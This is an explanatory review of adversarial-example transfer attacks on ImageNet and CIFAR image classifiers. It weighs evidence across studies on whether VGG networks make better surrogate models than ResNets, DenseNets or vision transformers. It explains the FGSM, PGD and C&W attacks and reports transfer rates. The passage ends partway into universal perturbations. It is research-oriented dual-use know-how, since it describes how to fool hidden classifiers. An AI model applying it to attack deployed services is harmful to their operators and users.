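# VGG networks as surrogates for transfer attacks on image classifiers

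## Transfer attacks and the networks being compared

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "washer" or "airplane". Researchers usually compare classifiers on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The best classifiers for most of the past decade have been neural networks. An attacker can change the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph so slightly that a person barely notices, but enough that the network returns a wrong label. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example.

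The usual way of finding such a change requires access to the network's internals. A transfer attack avoids this requirement by using two networks. The attacker computes the change on a network they hold, called the surrogate (or source model), and submits the altered photograph to the target model, whose internals they cannot inspect. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) describe the typical case, in which a web service labels images with a secret network and the attacker runs the attack on a public network and uploads the result. In their version, the attacker gets one attempt and no feedback. The main alternative is to estimate the target's behaviour by sending it queries, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Skip Connections Matter* that this takes a great many queries and may expose the attacker.

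The attacker still has to choose a surrogate. Several studies have found that VGG, a plain network from 2014, works better than deeper and more accurate networks, while others have found that it works no better or works worse.

### How the perturbation is made

A network's loss, J(x, y), measures how wrong the network is about an image x whose true label is y. For the classifiers here, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, can also compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel. An attacker can use this input gradient to decide which way to change each pixel to increase the loss.

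The simplest attack takes one step in that direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The formula comes from approximating the loss as linear near x, so that a small perturbation η raises it by about η · ∇ₓJ. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the attacker maximises this rise by changing every input value by ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The predicted rise is then ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, a sum of 150,528 terms for a 224 × 224 colour image. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate the effect of having many inputs with a linear model. If its n weights have average magnitude m, the perturbation changes the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each input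 stays at ε.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept to budgets of 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Wu and colleagues call 16, about 6% of the full range, a typical setting for transfer attacks. Petrov and Hospedales note that rounding can undo attacks with very small budgets, because ordinary image files store whole numbers.

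One large step relies on the loss staying roughly linear all the way out to ε. Kurakin and colleagues replaced it with many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one:

> x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the range 0 to 255. This is the iterated attack, I-FGSM, also called the basic iterative method (BIM) or IGSM. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 when ε is 16. Many later papers instead set α to ε divided by the number of steps.

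Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same as BIM. The only real difference is that PGD starts from a random point within ±ε of the image. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists this and a second difference, that PGD projects the result back onto the allowed region after each step instead of clipping it, but the two operations are identical when each pixel has its own limit. Wu and colleagues name a third, that PGD may take steps larger than ε divided by the number of steps, but the original BIM settings of Kurakin and colleagues already do this (steps of 1, where 16/20 would be 0.8). The random start seems to matter little when the network is attacked directly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several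 small images and got nearly the same final loss every time. The end points lay far apart, however, so they may not transfer equally well.

All these formulas describe an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. On ImageNet that can be a modest success, since many classes are similar. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance and reduces the loss for that label, which means replacing y with the chosen label and the plus sign with a minus. This is much harder. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet networks directly. Targeted FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time at every setting, while I-FGSM with ten steps did well on all 18.

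### Why it carries over, and how to count it

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a perturbation fitted to one network can fool another without being the best one for the target. It only needs a large enough ε and a positive dot product with the target's own input gradient, so that it raises the target's loss on balance. In their view, networks that learn the same task from similar data compute similar functions, so their gradients partly agree.

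Goodfellow and colleagues tested this idea on handwritten digits by making adversarial examples on a deep network and passing them to a shallow softmax classifier, which is close to linear. On images that both models got wrong, the shallow model chose the same wrong digit as the deep one 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, was 54.3%. The gap fits the theory that a shared linear component carries the attack across, though they concede that the theory leaves some of the transferred mistakes unexplained. Handwritten digits are also very different from ImageNet images. The dot-product condition strictly applies only near the original image, and a perturbation budget of 16 can take the attacker well outside that region.

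Images that fool one network only sometimes fool another. Su and colleagues report that I-FGSM fools the network it runs on in more than 99% of cases. When Wu and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD on ResNet-152, the resulting images fooled Inception-v3 26.56% of the time.

That last figure is a transfer rate, the share of images perturbed using the surrogate that the target misclassifies. For targeted attacks, a stricter measure is the share that the target assigns to the chosen label, which Su and colleagues call the matching rate. The choice of test images affects the rate. Wu and colleagues used photographs that all their surrogates classify correctly, but they did not require the same of Inception-v3, so it may have misclassified some of them even without the perturbation. Su and colleagues also excluded images that the surrogate gets wrong. They then repeated the experiment on the 327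 photographs, out of 1,000, that all 18 networks label correctly, and the results agreed with the main ones. Testing on a target from the same family as the surrogate, such as VGG-19 for a perturbation made on VGG-16, inflates the rate because the two networks share a design.

### VGG

VGG is named after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, where Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) studied how much depth alone improves a classifier. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, they kept the design as uniform as they could and added layers.

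Most of those layers are convolutions. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a map, or channel, showing how strongly its pattern appears at each position. All of VGG's filters cover 3 × 3 positions. Each convolution is followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network also applies max-pooling at five points, which keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 square and so halves the height and width.

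VGG-16 takes a 224 × 224 image through five blocks:

- two convolutions with 64 filters each, then pooling
- two with 128, then pooling
- three with 256, then pooling
- three with 512, then pooling
- three more with 512, then pooling

The last convolutional block outputs a 7 × 7 grid with 512 channels, or 25,088 numbers. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives every number from the layer before. The first two have 4,096 units each, and the third has 1,000, one for each ImageNet class. A softmax then turns the final scores into probabilities. The 16 in VGG-16 counts the thirteen convolutional layers and the three fully connected ones. VGG-19 differs only in having a fourth convolutional layer in each of the last three blocks.

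VGG networks use stacks of 3 × 3 convolutional layers. Three in a row cover the same 7 × 7 area as a single 7 × 7 layer, but they use 27C² weights instead of 49C² for C channels and allow two extra ReLUs. Most of VGG-16's parameters are in its fully connected layers, the first of which holds about 103 million of the network's 138 million.

### Batch normalization

The original VGG has no batch normalization, because the technique did not exist yet. Simonyan and Zisserman tried an older method, local response normalization, in an 11-layer version, but it brought no improvement, so they left it out of the deeper networks.

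Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the newer technique some months later to speed up training. Training works through the images in small batches. For each channel, a batch normalization layer takes the mean μ and variance σ² of the activations over the current batch, and computes

> y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + δ) + β

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its other weights, so it can undo the normalization where that helps. Once training ends, fixed averages take the place of the batch statistics, and the layer becomes one multiplication and one addition per channel. An attacker working on a finished network therefore meets a fixed linear rescaling. If batch normalization changes how well perturbations transfer, the change has to come mostly through the weights that training arrives at.

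VGG-BN, a common later variant, adds a batch-normalization layer between every convolution and its ReLU. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg*, a widely used implementation, a single switch turns these layers on. They add 8,448 parameters to VGG-16, a scale and a shift for each of its 4,224 convolutional channels, and accuracy goes from 71.6% to 73.4%. Papers do not always use different names for the two versions. For example, the target that Wu and colleagues label "VGG19" is the batch-normalized version. Below, "plain VGG" means the original design.

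### ResNet and DenseNet

Simply stacking more layers stops working soon after VGG's depth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained VGG-style networks of 18 and 34 layers, with batch normalization, and the deeper one made more errors on ImageNet (28.54% against 27.94%). Their remedy was the skip connection. A block of two or three layers computes some function F(x) of its input, and the skip connection carries the input around those layers and adds it back:

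> y = F(x) + x

The bypassed layers are called the residual branch. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, and He and colleagues went on to build a 152-layer network. Skip connections also change how gradients travel back to the pixels. Each block outputs y = F(x) + x, where F is the residual branch, so the derivative of y with respect to x is the derivative of F plus 1. Part of the gradient therefore passes each block unchanged, whereas in VGG the whole gradient has to go through every layer.

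DenseNet goes further in the same direction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, divided the network into dense blocks, and within a block each layer receives the outputs of all the layers before it. It receives them side by side, as separate channels, where a ResNet would add them together:

> xₗ = Hₗ([x₀, x₁, …, xₗ₋₁])

Here Hₗ stands for batch normalization, a ReLU and a convolution, in that order. Since the outputs of earlier layers stay available, each layer needs to add only a few dozen channels, which keeps DenseNets small.

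Both designs use batch normalization throughout and replace VGG's three large fully connected layers with an average over positions and a single fully connected layer. Swapping VGG-16 for a ResNet-152 changes the normalization, the connections, the depth and the final layers, so a difference in transfer rate could come from any of them.

### The reference networks, and why VGG is a surprise

Su and colleagues report these figures for some of the networks they compared. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-ranked label is correct.

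| Network | Year | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | 138 | 71.5% |
| VGG-19 | 2014 | 19 | 144 | 71.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 2015 | 48 | 23.9 | 78.0% |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 2016 | 152 | 60.6 | 77.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2017 | 121 | 8.2 | 74.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2017 | 161 | 29.0 | 77.6% |

These older reference networks are no longer among the most accurate. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists a ResNet-152 that reaches 82.3% accuracy through a newer training recipe alone, and a large vision transformer, ViT-H/14, at 88.6%. The old networks remain convenient for experiments because their trained weights are free and widely available. Petrov and Hospedales add a security reason, which is that web services have an incentive to build on the same public models.

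Su and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on VGG networks transferred well to all the other networks they tried, while most examples from the other networks worked only within their own family. Someone picking a surrogate from the table would probably have passed over VGG for two reasons. If perturbations transfer because networks trained on the same task learn similar functions, a more accurate network should resemble a good target more closely, and VGG-16 mislabels 28.5% of the test photographs, compared with 22.2% for ResNet-v2-152. ResNets and DenseNets also share batch normalization and shortcuts between layers, which plain VGG lacks.

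## The evidence that VGG is the best single surrogate

Most of the evidence for VGG comes from three studies published between 2018 and 2020. The largest, by Su and colleagues, compared 18 networks.

### Eighteen networks attacked from one another

Su and colleagues attacked each of their 18 ImageNet networks with images made on every other one, for a total of 306 ordered pairs. Besides the VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets, they included AlexNet (an eight-layer network from 2012 that resembles a shorter VGG), five Inception networks (whose blocks run filters of several sizes side by side), three small MobileNets, and NASNet, whose design came from an automated search. They made all the perturbations from the same pool of 1,000 randomly chosen validation photographs.

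They ran four attacks. FGSM and I-FGSM work within a fixed budget. The other two look for the smallest perturbation that does the job. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) starts from an image x and solves

> minimise over x′:  λ · f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖²
>
> f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

where Zᵢ is the score the network gives class i before the softmax and t is the label the attacker wants. The term f shrinks as the score for t catches up with the others, and it stops shrinking once t leads by κ. The constant λ sets how much success counts against size. A higher κ forces a larger perturbation, which usually transfers better. The fourth attack, EAD-L1, adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

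For each attack, Su and colleagues drew heatmaps with one row per surrogate and one column per target, and coloured each cell by the transfer rate. The rows for VGG-16 and VGG-19 formed what they call "stripe patterns", because images made with these two networks fooled targets from every family. Under I-FGSM, the transfer rate was close to 100% between two ResNets, two DenseNets or the two VGGs, but could be much lower between families.

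The stripes appeared for all four attacks, in both untargeted and targeted versions. Su and colleagues also write that the most transferable family "may vary with different attacks", which does not quite fit this pattern, so VGG's lead was probably clearer in some heatmaps than in others. They counted a targeted attack as successful if the chosen label was among the target model's top five, but success rates were still far lower than for untargeted attacks. FGSM rarely produces the chosen label even on the surrogate, so VGG's lead in targeted attacks must come mainly from the other three methods.

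Su and colleagues tested I-FGSM with large perturbation budgets. Their main heatmap uses an ε of 0.3, and two more use 0.1 and 0.2. They state a pixel scale of 0 to 1 only for C&W and EAD-L1. It probably applies to I-FGSM too, because the smallest successful perturbations they report for AlexNet are around 0.03, and rounding would erase a change that small on a 0 to 255 scale. An ε of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 then means about 26, 51 or 77 levels out of 255, compared with the usual 16, and a change of 77 levels is plainly visible. VGG's rows stood out at all three budgets, but these I-FGSM results don't show what happens at smaller ones.

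Differences in image size might also have inflated VGG's untargeted rates. Resizing a perturbed image weakens the perturbation, so Su and colleagues cropped the image when the target took smaller images than the surrogate, and added a white border when it took larger ones. VGG takes 224 × 224 images and Inception-v3 normally takes 299 × 299. At those sizes the border would fill 44% of Inception-v3's input, which might cause some mistakes by itself. The border is unlikely to account for the stripes, though, because DenseNets also take 224 × 224 images and would have had the same advantage, and a white border doesn't push a network towards a label the attacker has chosen.

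### VGG as the "stem" of later networks

Transfer between two networks was sometimes much stronger in one direction. Under I-FGSM, images made on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but images made on Inception-v2 did not transfer very well to VGG. Similarity can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

Su and colleagues suggest that the explanation may be VGG's "simple convolutional nature", which they call the stem of all other networks. They don't develop the idea, but one possibility is that later networks still contain stacks of ordinary convolutions, plus parts of their own. A perturbation made on VGG can exploit only the components VGG has, and most targets share them. A perturbation made on Inception-v2 may partly exploit its parallel branches or batch normalization, which would not help against VGG because VGG lacks them.

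AlexNet is hard to reconcile with this explanation. It is older and simpler than VGG and also consists of plain convolutions followed by fully connected layers, so it is at least as good a candidate for the stem, but both VGGs transferred better. AlexNet's filters may be too coarse (its first two layers use 11 × 11 and 5 × 5 filters) or its accuracy of 56.9% too low, but either reason would mean that simplicity alone doesn't make a network a good surrogate. The family tree also can't be literal, because Inception-v1 came out in the same year as VGG.

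The asymmetry in the Inception-v2 example may arise partly because Inception-v2 is easier to fool than VGG-16. Su and colleagues measured the smallest I-FGSM perturbation that makes each network output a randomly chosen wrong label. No network more accurate than VGG-16 was harder to fool by this measure, and Inception-v2 is more accurate (73.9% against 71.5%). Some asymmetry would therefore occur whatever the surrogates were like. This objection doesn't apply to the stripes, because they come from comparing different surrogates against the same target, and VGG still does better than the others there.

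### Two VGGs against the Inception family

Petrov and Hospedales compared fewer networks but with tighter controls. They tested VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception, a relative of Inception that filters each channel separately. They used about 100 photographs from each of five randomly chosen classes. All five networks labelled every photograph correctly with at least 98% confidence, so any mistake on a perturbed copy was very likely due to the perturbation.

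They worried that testing at one or two settings favours whichever attack those settings suit. So they ran untargeted FGSM, I-FGSM and C&W far beyond a normal budget, with an ε of 100 for FGSM and 100 steps for I-FGSM. They then clipped each result to within 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 150 levels of the original photograph, and rounded the pixels to whole numbers. This gives a curve for each pair of networks instead of a single figure. It also holds C&W to the same pixel limits on every surrogate, which Su and colleagues did not do.

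VGG-19 and VGG-16 were the best single surrogates under all three attacks. Inception-ResNet-v2 was the next best under FGSM and C&W. Petrov and Hospedales also computed perturbations on several networks at once. Combining the two VGGs worked better than using either one alone under FGSM, and under I-FGSM for small perturbations. Under C&W, the combinations did worse than any single network.

Their success rates look high partly because the averages include the surrogate itself. Images made on VGG-19 with C&W fooled the networks 48% of the time at a limit of 10 levels and 62% at a limit of 20. If these averages cover the five single networks, and both VGGs got every image wrong, the three Inception-type networks were fooled only 13% and 37% of the time. If the VGGs got some images right, the figures for the other three would be higher. But averages like these should favour an Inception-type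 surrogate over a VGG, because it has two relatives among the five networks and each VGG has only one.

The I-FGSM result is harder to trust because Petrov and Hospedales ran the attacks on preprocessed images and list a single step size, 1, for all networks. VGG's preprocessing shifts the colours but leaves each channel 255 levels wide, while Inception's compresses the range to between −1 and 1. Unless they rescaled the step, it moved a VGG pixel by one level and an Inception pixel by half its range. Steps that coarse could easily spoil an iterated attack. The FGSM comparison avoids this problem because FGSM takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clipping it to 20 levels makes the change plus or minus 20 however long the step was. VGG also led in that comparison, so the ranking does not depend on the I-FGSM runs.

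Petrov and Hospedales tested Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception, which both have skip connections, but no plain ResNet or DenseNet. Their study therefore doesn't show how VGG compares with the networks an attacker would most likely consider instead.

### VGG and ResNet retrained from different starts

Training the same design from different random starting weights produces different networks, so with only one trained copy of each design, VGG's lead could be an accident of one training run. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *TREND* by averaging over five copies of each design, trained from different random starts.

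Most of their evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, each 32 × 32 pixels. They compared several ResNets with VGG-11 and VGG-19, each with and without batch normalization. The main attack was untargeted PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 8. They counted only photographs that both the surrogate and the target label correctly, and divided the number that fooled the target by the number that had fooled the surrogate.

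Adversarial images made on the VGGs fooled ResNets more often than images made on ResNets fooled the VGGs. The same held on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, where the tests also included DenseNet-121 and a wide ResNet, transfer was much weaker overall, and the pattern held only "to certain extent". The paper still recommends VGG to attackers because its average transfer over all targets was high on every dataset.

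The comparison between directions is weaker evidence than it looks. Ravikumar and colleagues also found that ResNets are easy targets in general, so VGG-to-ResNet transfer would tend to beat the reverse even if the two were equally good surrogates. VGG's average as a surrogate is better evidence, but they interpret it inconsistently. They attribute VGG's high average as a target to transfer between VGGs, but make no allowance for those same transfers in its average as a surrogate. The ResNets also had relatives in the comparison, so it is hard to say which family gained more from transfer between related models.

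Ravikumar and colleagues also trained ten copies of three of the designs and measured how often images made on one copy fooled another copy of the same design. They trained some copies with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and others with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

| Design | PGD, CIFAR-10, SGD | PGD, CIFAR-10, Adam | PGD, CIFAR-100, SGD | C&W (κ = 30), CIFAR-10, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
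| ResNet-18 | 89.9% | 98.2% | 88.5% | 82.9% |
| VGG-11, plain | 58.6% | 51.8% | 66.4% | 95.1% |
| VGG-11 with batch normalization | 83.0% | 49.1% | 71.5% | 86.8% |

These transfers are all between identical designs, so we can't use them to judge which version of VGG is better at fooling a ResNet. But they show how much the ranking depends on the attack and the training method. With SGD, plain VGG-11 comes last of the three under PGD and first under C&W.

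The C&W column, however, compares perturbations of different sizes. The largest pixel change averaged about 33 levels on plain VGG-11, 27 on VGG-11 with batch normalization and 22 on ResNet-18, and the three models rank in the same order by transfer rate. Larger perturbations may also have helped VGG in the C&W and EAD-L1 heatmaps of Su and colleagues, since neither attack has a fixed budget and fooling the VGGs takes relatively large perturbations.

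PGD often failed to fool the surrogate itself when that surrogate was plain VGG-11. In the SGD-trained copies, it succeeded on an average of 7,039 images, while C&W with κ = 0 succeeded on 8,477 from the same pool. In the Adam-trained copies, the figures were 3,288 and 8,277. With batch normalization and SGD, PGD fooled the surrogate on almost every image. Ravikumar and colleagues calculate the transfer rate only over images that fooled the surrogate, so it excludes the failures. Counting them lowers the 58.6% for plain VGG-11 to at most 49%, and the lower figure is the relevant one for an attacker with one attempt per image.

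The best surrogate at a perturbation budget of 8 may not be the best at 16. Ravikumar and colleagues measured transfer on CIFAR-10 at 20 budgets and found that the curves for different surrogate-target pairs cross.

### How far the studies confirm one another

All three studies found that VGG was the best surrogate or among the best, using different software, photographs and ways of counting. The evidence is mostly about plain VGG and untargeted attacks. Only Su and colleagues tested targeted transfer, and only Ravikumar and colleagues tested VGG with batch normalization, which they did on small CIFAR images.

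Su and colleagues take their accuracy figures for VGG from TensorFlow's Slim library, and Petrov and Hospedales used the networks that come with Keras. Both libraries distribute converted copies of the weights that Simonyan and Zisserman released, so the two studies very likely used the same trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 as surrogates. They also share two targets, Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. Petrov and Hospedales therefore provide a good check on one part of the earlier result, VGG's advantage over Inception networks, but they don't test whether a separately trained VGG would behave the same way.

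Ravikumar and colleagues provide that test on CIFAR, but probably not on ImageNet. They report a spread across training runs only for the CIFAR accuracies, and their ImageNet accuracies match, to two decimal places, the ones PyTorch publishes for its downloadable weights. This suggests they used only one copy of each ImageNet network. Their VGG-19 would at least be a different copy from the Oxford one, and they found the weaker pattern on these ImageNet networks.

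That leaves two studies to inform the choice between VGG and a ResNet or DenseNet on ImageNet. With iterated attacks, Su and colleagues tested perturbation budgets of about 26 and above, and Ravikumar and colleagues tested 8, so neither used the usual 16.

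## Measurements in which VGG is no better or worse

Other researchers have run similar comparisons and found that VGG performed about as well as other surrogates or much worse. Their experiments differ from the three studies above in ways that could affect the results, including the version of VGG, the size of the perturbations, the attack and the choice of targets.

### Batch-normalized VGG against ResNets and DenseNets

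VGG was the worst surrogate in a comparison by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, 2018), who are not the team behind *Skip Connections Matter*. They attacked each of six ImageNet networks with examples made on the others, using PyTorch's trained weights and 5,000 validation photographs that all the networks label correctly. The perturbation budget was 15, close to the usual 16, and I-FGSM took five steps of size 5. In the table below, each column is a surrogate, each row is a target, and each cell gives the transfer rate in percent for FGSM, then for I-FGSM.

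| Target | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-13-BN | VGG-16-BN | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 48.5 / 57.2 | 35.5 / 26.8 | 35.2 / 26.1 | 49.3 / 63.8 | 45.7 / 56.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 36.9 / 43.4 | – | 14.8 / 10.8 | 15.6 / 11.1 | 34.4 / 50.7 | 33.8 / 54.6 |
| VGG-13-BN | 51.8 / 58.0 | 38.9 / 41.6 | – | 61.9 / 91.1 | 47.6 / 58.7 | 48.6 / 56.0 |
| VGG-16-BN | 45.1 / 51.7 | 33.1 / 40.0 | 58.8 / 90.7 | – | 41.0 / 57.8 | 41.3 / 55.9 |
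| DenseNet-121 | 41.1 / 49.2 | 33.2 / 46.9 | 19.1 / 15.9 | 21.1 / 16.8 | – | 43.4 / 78.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 30.0 / 35.8 | 28.7 / 43.2 | 13.8 / 11.7 | 15.8 / 13.2 | 38.5 / 73.6 | – |

I-FGSM images made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13-BN 58.7% of the time, but those made on VGG-13-BN fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. (The paper's text gives 19.1% for the second rate, which is the FGSM figure.) Ravikumar and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry, with images made on VGG fooling ResNets more easily than images made on ResNets fooled VGG.

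Comparing surrogates on the same target is more informative than comparing directions of transfer. Against DenseNet-121, I-FGSM succeeded 49.2% of the time with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, 46.9% with ResNet-101 and 16.8% with VGG-16-BN. None of the three surrogates is a DenseNet, so membership in the target's model family can't explain the gap.

Iterating the attack made the VGGs even worse surrogates. With ResNet and DenseNet surrogates, five steps succeeded more often than one on every target. With VGG-16-BN, the extra steps lowered the average success rate against the four targets outside its family from 21.9% to 16.8%, but raised the rate against VGG-13-BN from 61.9% to 91.1%. They apparently fitted the perturbation to features that the two VGGs share but the other networks lack.

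Both VGGs in the table have batch normalization, whereas Su and colleagues and Petrov and Hospedales attacked from plain VGG, so the results are compatible. They suggest that advice to use "VGG" should specify the version. Someone who picked PyTorch's VGG-16-BN because it is more accurate than plain VGG-16 would have one of the two worst surrogates in the table. Batch normalization is an obvious possible cause, but testing this requires a plain VGG trained and attacked in the same way.

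### When each surrogate gets its own perturbation size

In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) found that adversarial images made on ResNets generally transferred best. They compared eight networks: a fine-tuned AlexNet, plain VGG-16 and VGG-19, two GoogLeNets (also called Inception-v1) and three ResNets. They used 10,000 training photographs, ten per class, that all eight networks label correctly.

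They computed one direction for each photograph and perturbed the photograph along it, stopping as soon as the surrogate's label changed. The direction was either the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM, the raw gradient, or a "hot/cold" direction that lowers the true class's score while raising the score of the most similar class. Few of these minimal perturbations transferred. With the sign of the gradient, 29.0% of the images made on VGG-16 fooled VGG-19, and 12.1% of those made on ResNet-101 fooled ResNet-50. With the other two directions, the highest rate for any pair was 10.0%, from ResNet-152 to AlexNet.

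But the perturbations differed in size. For one photograph of a tiger shark, the raw-gradient attack fooled VGG-16 by changing pixels by at most 1 level, but it needed changes of up to 9 levels to fool ResNet-152. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the ResNet images transferred better because their perturbations were stronger. An attacker allowed to change every pixel by up to 16 levels would not stop at 1 just because the surrogate was already fooled, so the ranking doesn't carry over to attacks with a fixed budget.

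Su and colleagues found VGG relatively hard to fool, the reverse of what Rozsa and colleagues found. The studies used different attacks, as Su and colleagues measured iterated attacks towards a chosen label. In both studies, though, the network that needed larger perturbations was the better surrogate.

Perturbation size may also help explain contradictory results for AlexNet. Rozsa and colleagues found that images made on AlexNet almost never fooled another network. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) instead ranks AlexNet as the best surrogate for 8 of the 14 attacks it covers, and ranks DenseNet-201 and the large RegNet-X-32GF among the worst. This supports the idea that simple networks make good surrogates, but AlexNet is even simpler than VGG. Su and colleagues had found both VGGs to be better surrogates than AlexNet.

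### Newer attacks and vision transformers

The attacks and the typical targets have changed since 2018. Many classifiers are now vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across them through a mechanism called attention. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) compared ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and VGG-16 as surrogates for eight untargeted attacks. It tested the adversarial images on nine networks, four of which were transformers or transformer-convolutional hybrids.

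GI-FGSM is the closest of the eight to I-FGSM. It adds momentum, a running total of earlier gradients that steadies the steps, and starts with a few large steps to build up that momentum. ANDA also works on gradients, averaging them over many variants of the image. P2FA, BFA, MFAA and ILPD are designed to disrupt the network's intermediate layers as well as its output. DiffAttack and LTA, Shaar and colleagues' method, change the image by altering an image generator's internal representation of it.

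Each cell below gives the success rates in percent for ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and VGG-16 as surrogates, in that order, with the highest in bold.

| Attack | Average of nine targets | MobileNetV2 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 83.4 / **90.6** / 67.5 | 97.8 / **98.5** / 96.7 | 83.1 / **95.3** / 69.8 | 39.4 / **57.7** / 15.2 |
| BFA | 82.7 / **89.0** / 78.9 | 92.8 / 93.1 / **97.4** | 85.7 / **89.8** / 88.6 | 49.5 / **66.6** / 30.4 |
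| MFAA | 67.0 / **71.9** / 65.4 | 84.7 / 77.6 / **93.1** | 70.8 / 71.0 / **78.1** | 24.0 / **43.6** / 22.0 |
| ANDA | 74.1 / **79.9** / 68.7 | 82.8 / 81.7 / **92.0** | 73.4 / **81.7** / 80.6 | 42.4 / **50.5** / 24.7 |
| GI-FGSM | 52.2 / **64.3** / 56.8 | 65.3 / 72.7 / **87.1** | 49.2 / 62.6 / **63.4** | 15.7 / **27.7** / 16.7 |
| ILPD | 74.4 / 78.5 / **79.3** | 86.0 / 85.8 / **97.2** | 71.1 / 76.2 / **86.2** | 46.1 / **55.0** / 32.9 |
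| DiffAttack | 51.1 / 59.8 / **65.7** | 51.5 / 54.7 / **78.8** | 47.0 / 54.9 / **68.5** | 29.4 / **43.1** / 38.8 |
| LTA | 89.9 / 92.4 / **98.4** | 91.4 / 89.6 / **99.9** | 82.9 / 86.1 / **98.4** | 71.3 / 81.7 / **93.7** |

On average, ResNet-152 was the best surrogate for five attacks and VGG-16 for three (ILPD, DiffAttack and LTA). These averages favor the ResNets, because they include the surrogate itself as a target and each ResNet also has the other ResNet among its targets. Excluding all three surrogates from the targets reduces ResNet-152's lead under GI-FGSM from 7.5 points to about 3, but VGG-16 still leads for only the same three attacks.

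VGG-16 did much better against convolutional targets than against ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. It was the best surrogate for seven of the eight attacks on MobileNetV2, a small network with batch normalization and skip connections, and for five on Inception-v3. Against ViT-B/16, it did worse than ResNet-152 for every attack except LTA.

The other transformers fall in between. Visformer keeps ordinary convolutions in its early layers, and Swin limits attention to small windows of the image. VGG-16 was the best surrogate for three attacks on each of these two models. Under BFA, it trailed ResNet-152 by 8.6 points on Visformer and by 36.2 on ViT-B/16. VGG's perturbations seem to lose more of their effect the less the target works like a convolutional network, but four transformers are too few to establish this. Su and colleagues tested no transformers in their 2018 comparison, so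 a VGG that would have topped it could rank lower in one that includes them, even if it is still as good a surrogate for the older targets.

The choice of attack matters about as much. P2FA was the most successful of the seven existing attacks on both ResNets but only fourth on VGG-16. One possible reason is that researchers develop and test new attacks mostly on ResNets. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), for example, benchmarks more than a hundred attacks, using ResNet-50 unless stated otherwise. Attacks on intermediate layers also require choosing a layer, and a good choice in a ResNet may have no equivalent in VGG. Shaar and colleagues used each attack's recommended settings, so VGG might have done better with settings chosen for it.

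VGG gets its best result under LTA, but LTA enforces the perturbation limit less strictly. It penalises changes above 16 levels without clipping them, so some pixels may exceed the limit. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 did so well because its features are simple and generic, but they don't test this. All the results come from a single random seed, so the smallest gaps, such as 79.3% against 78.5% under ILPD, are hard to interpret.

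### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to almost any photograph to change its label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built theirs from 10,000 training images, which they went through one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to fool the network, they found the smallest extra change that would, added it to the pattern, and trimmed the result to a size limit of 10.

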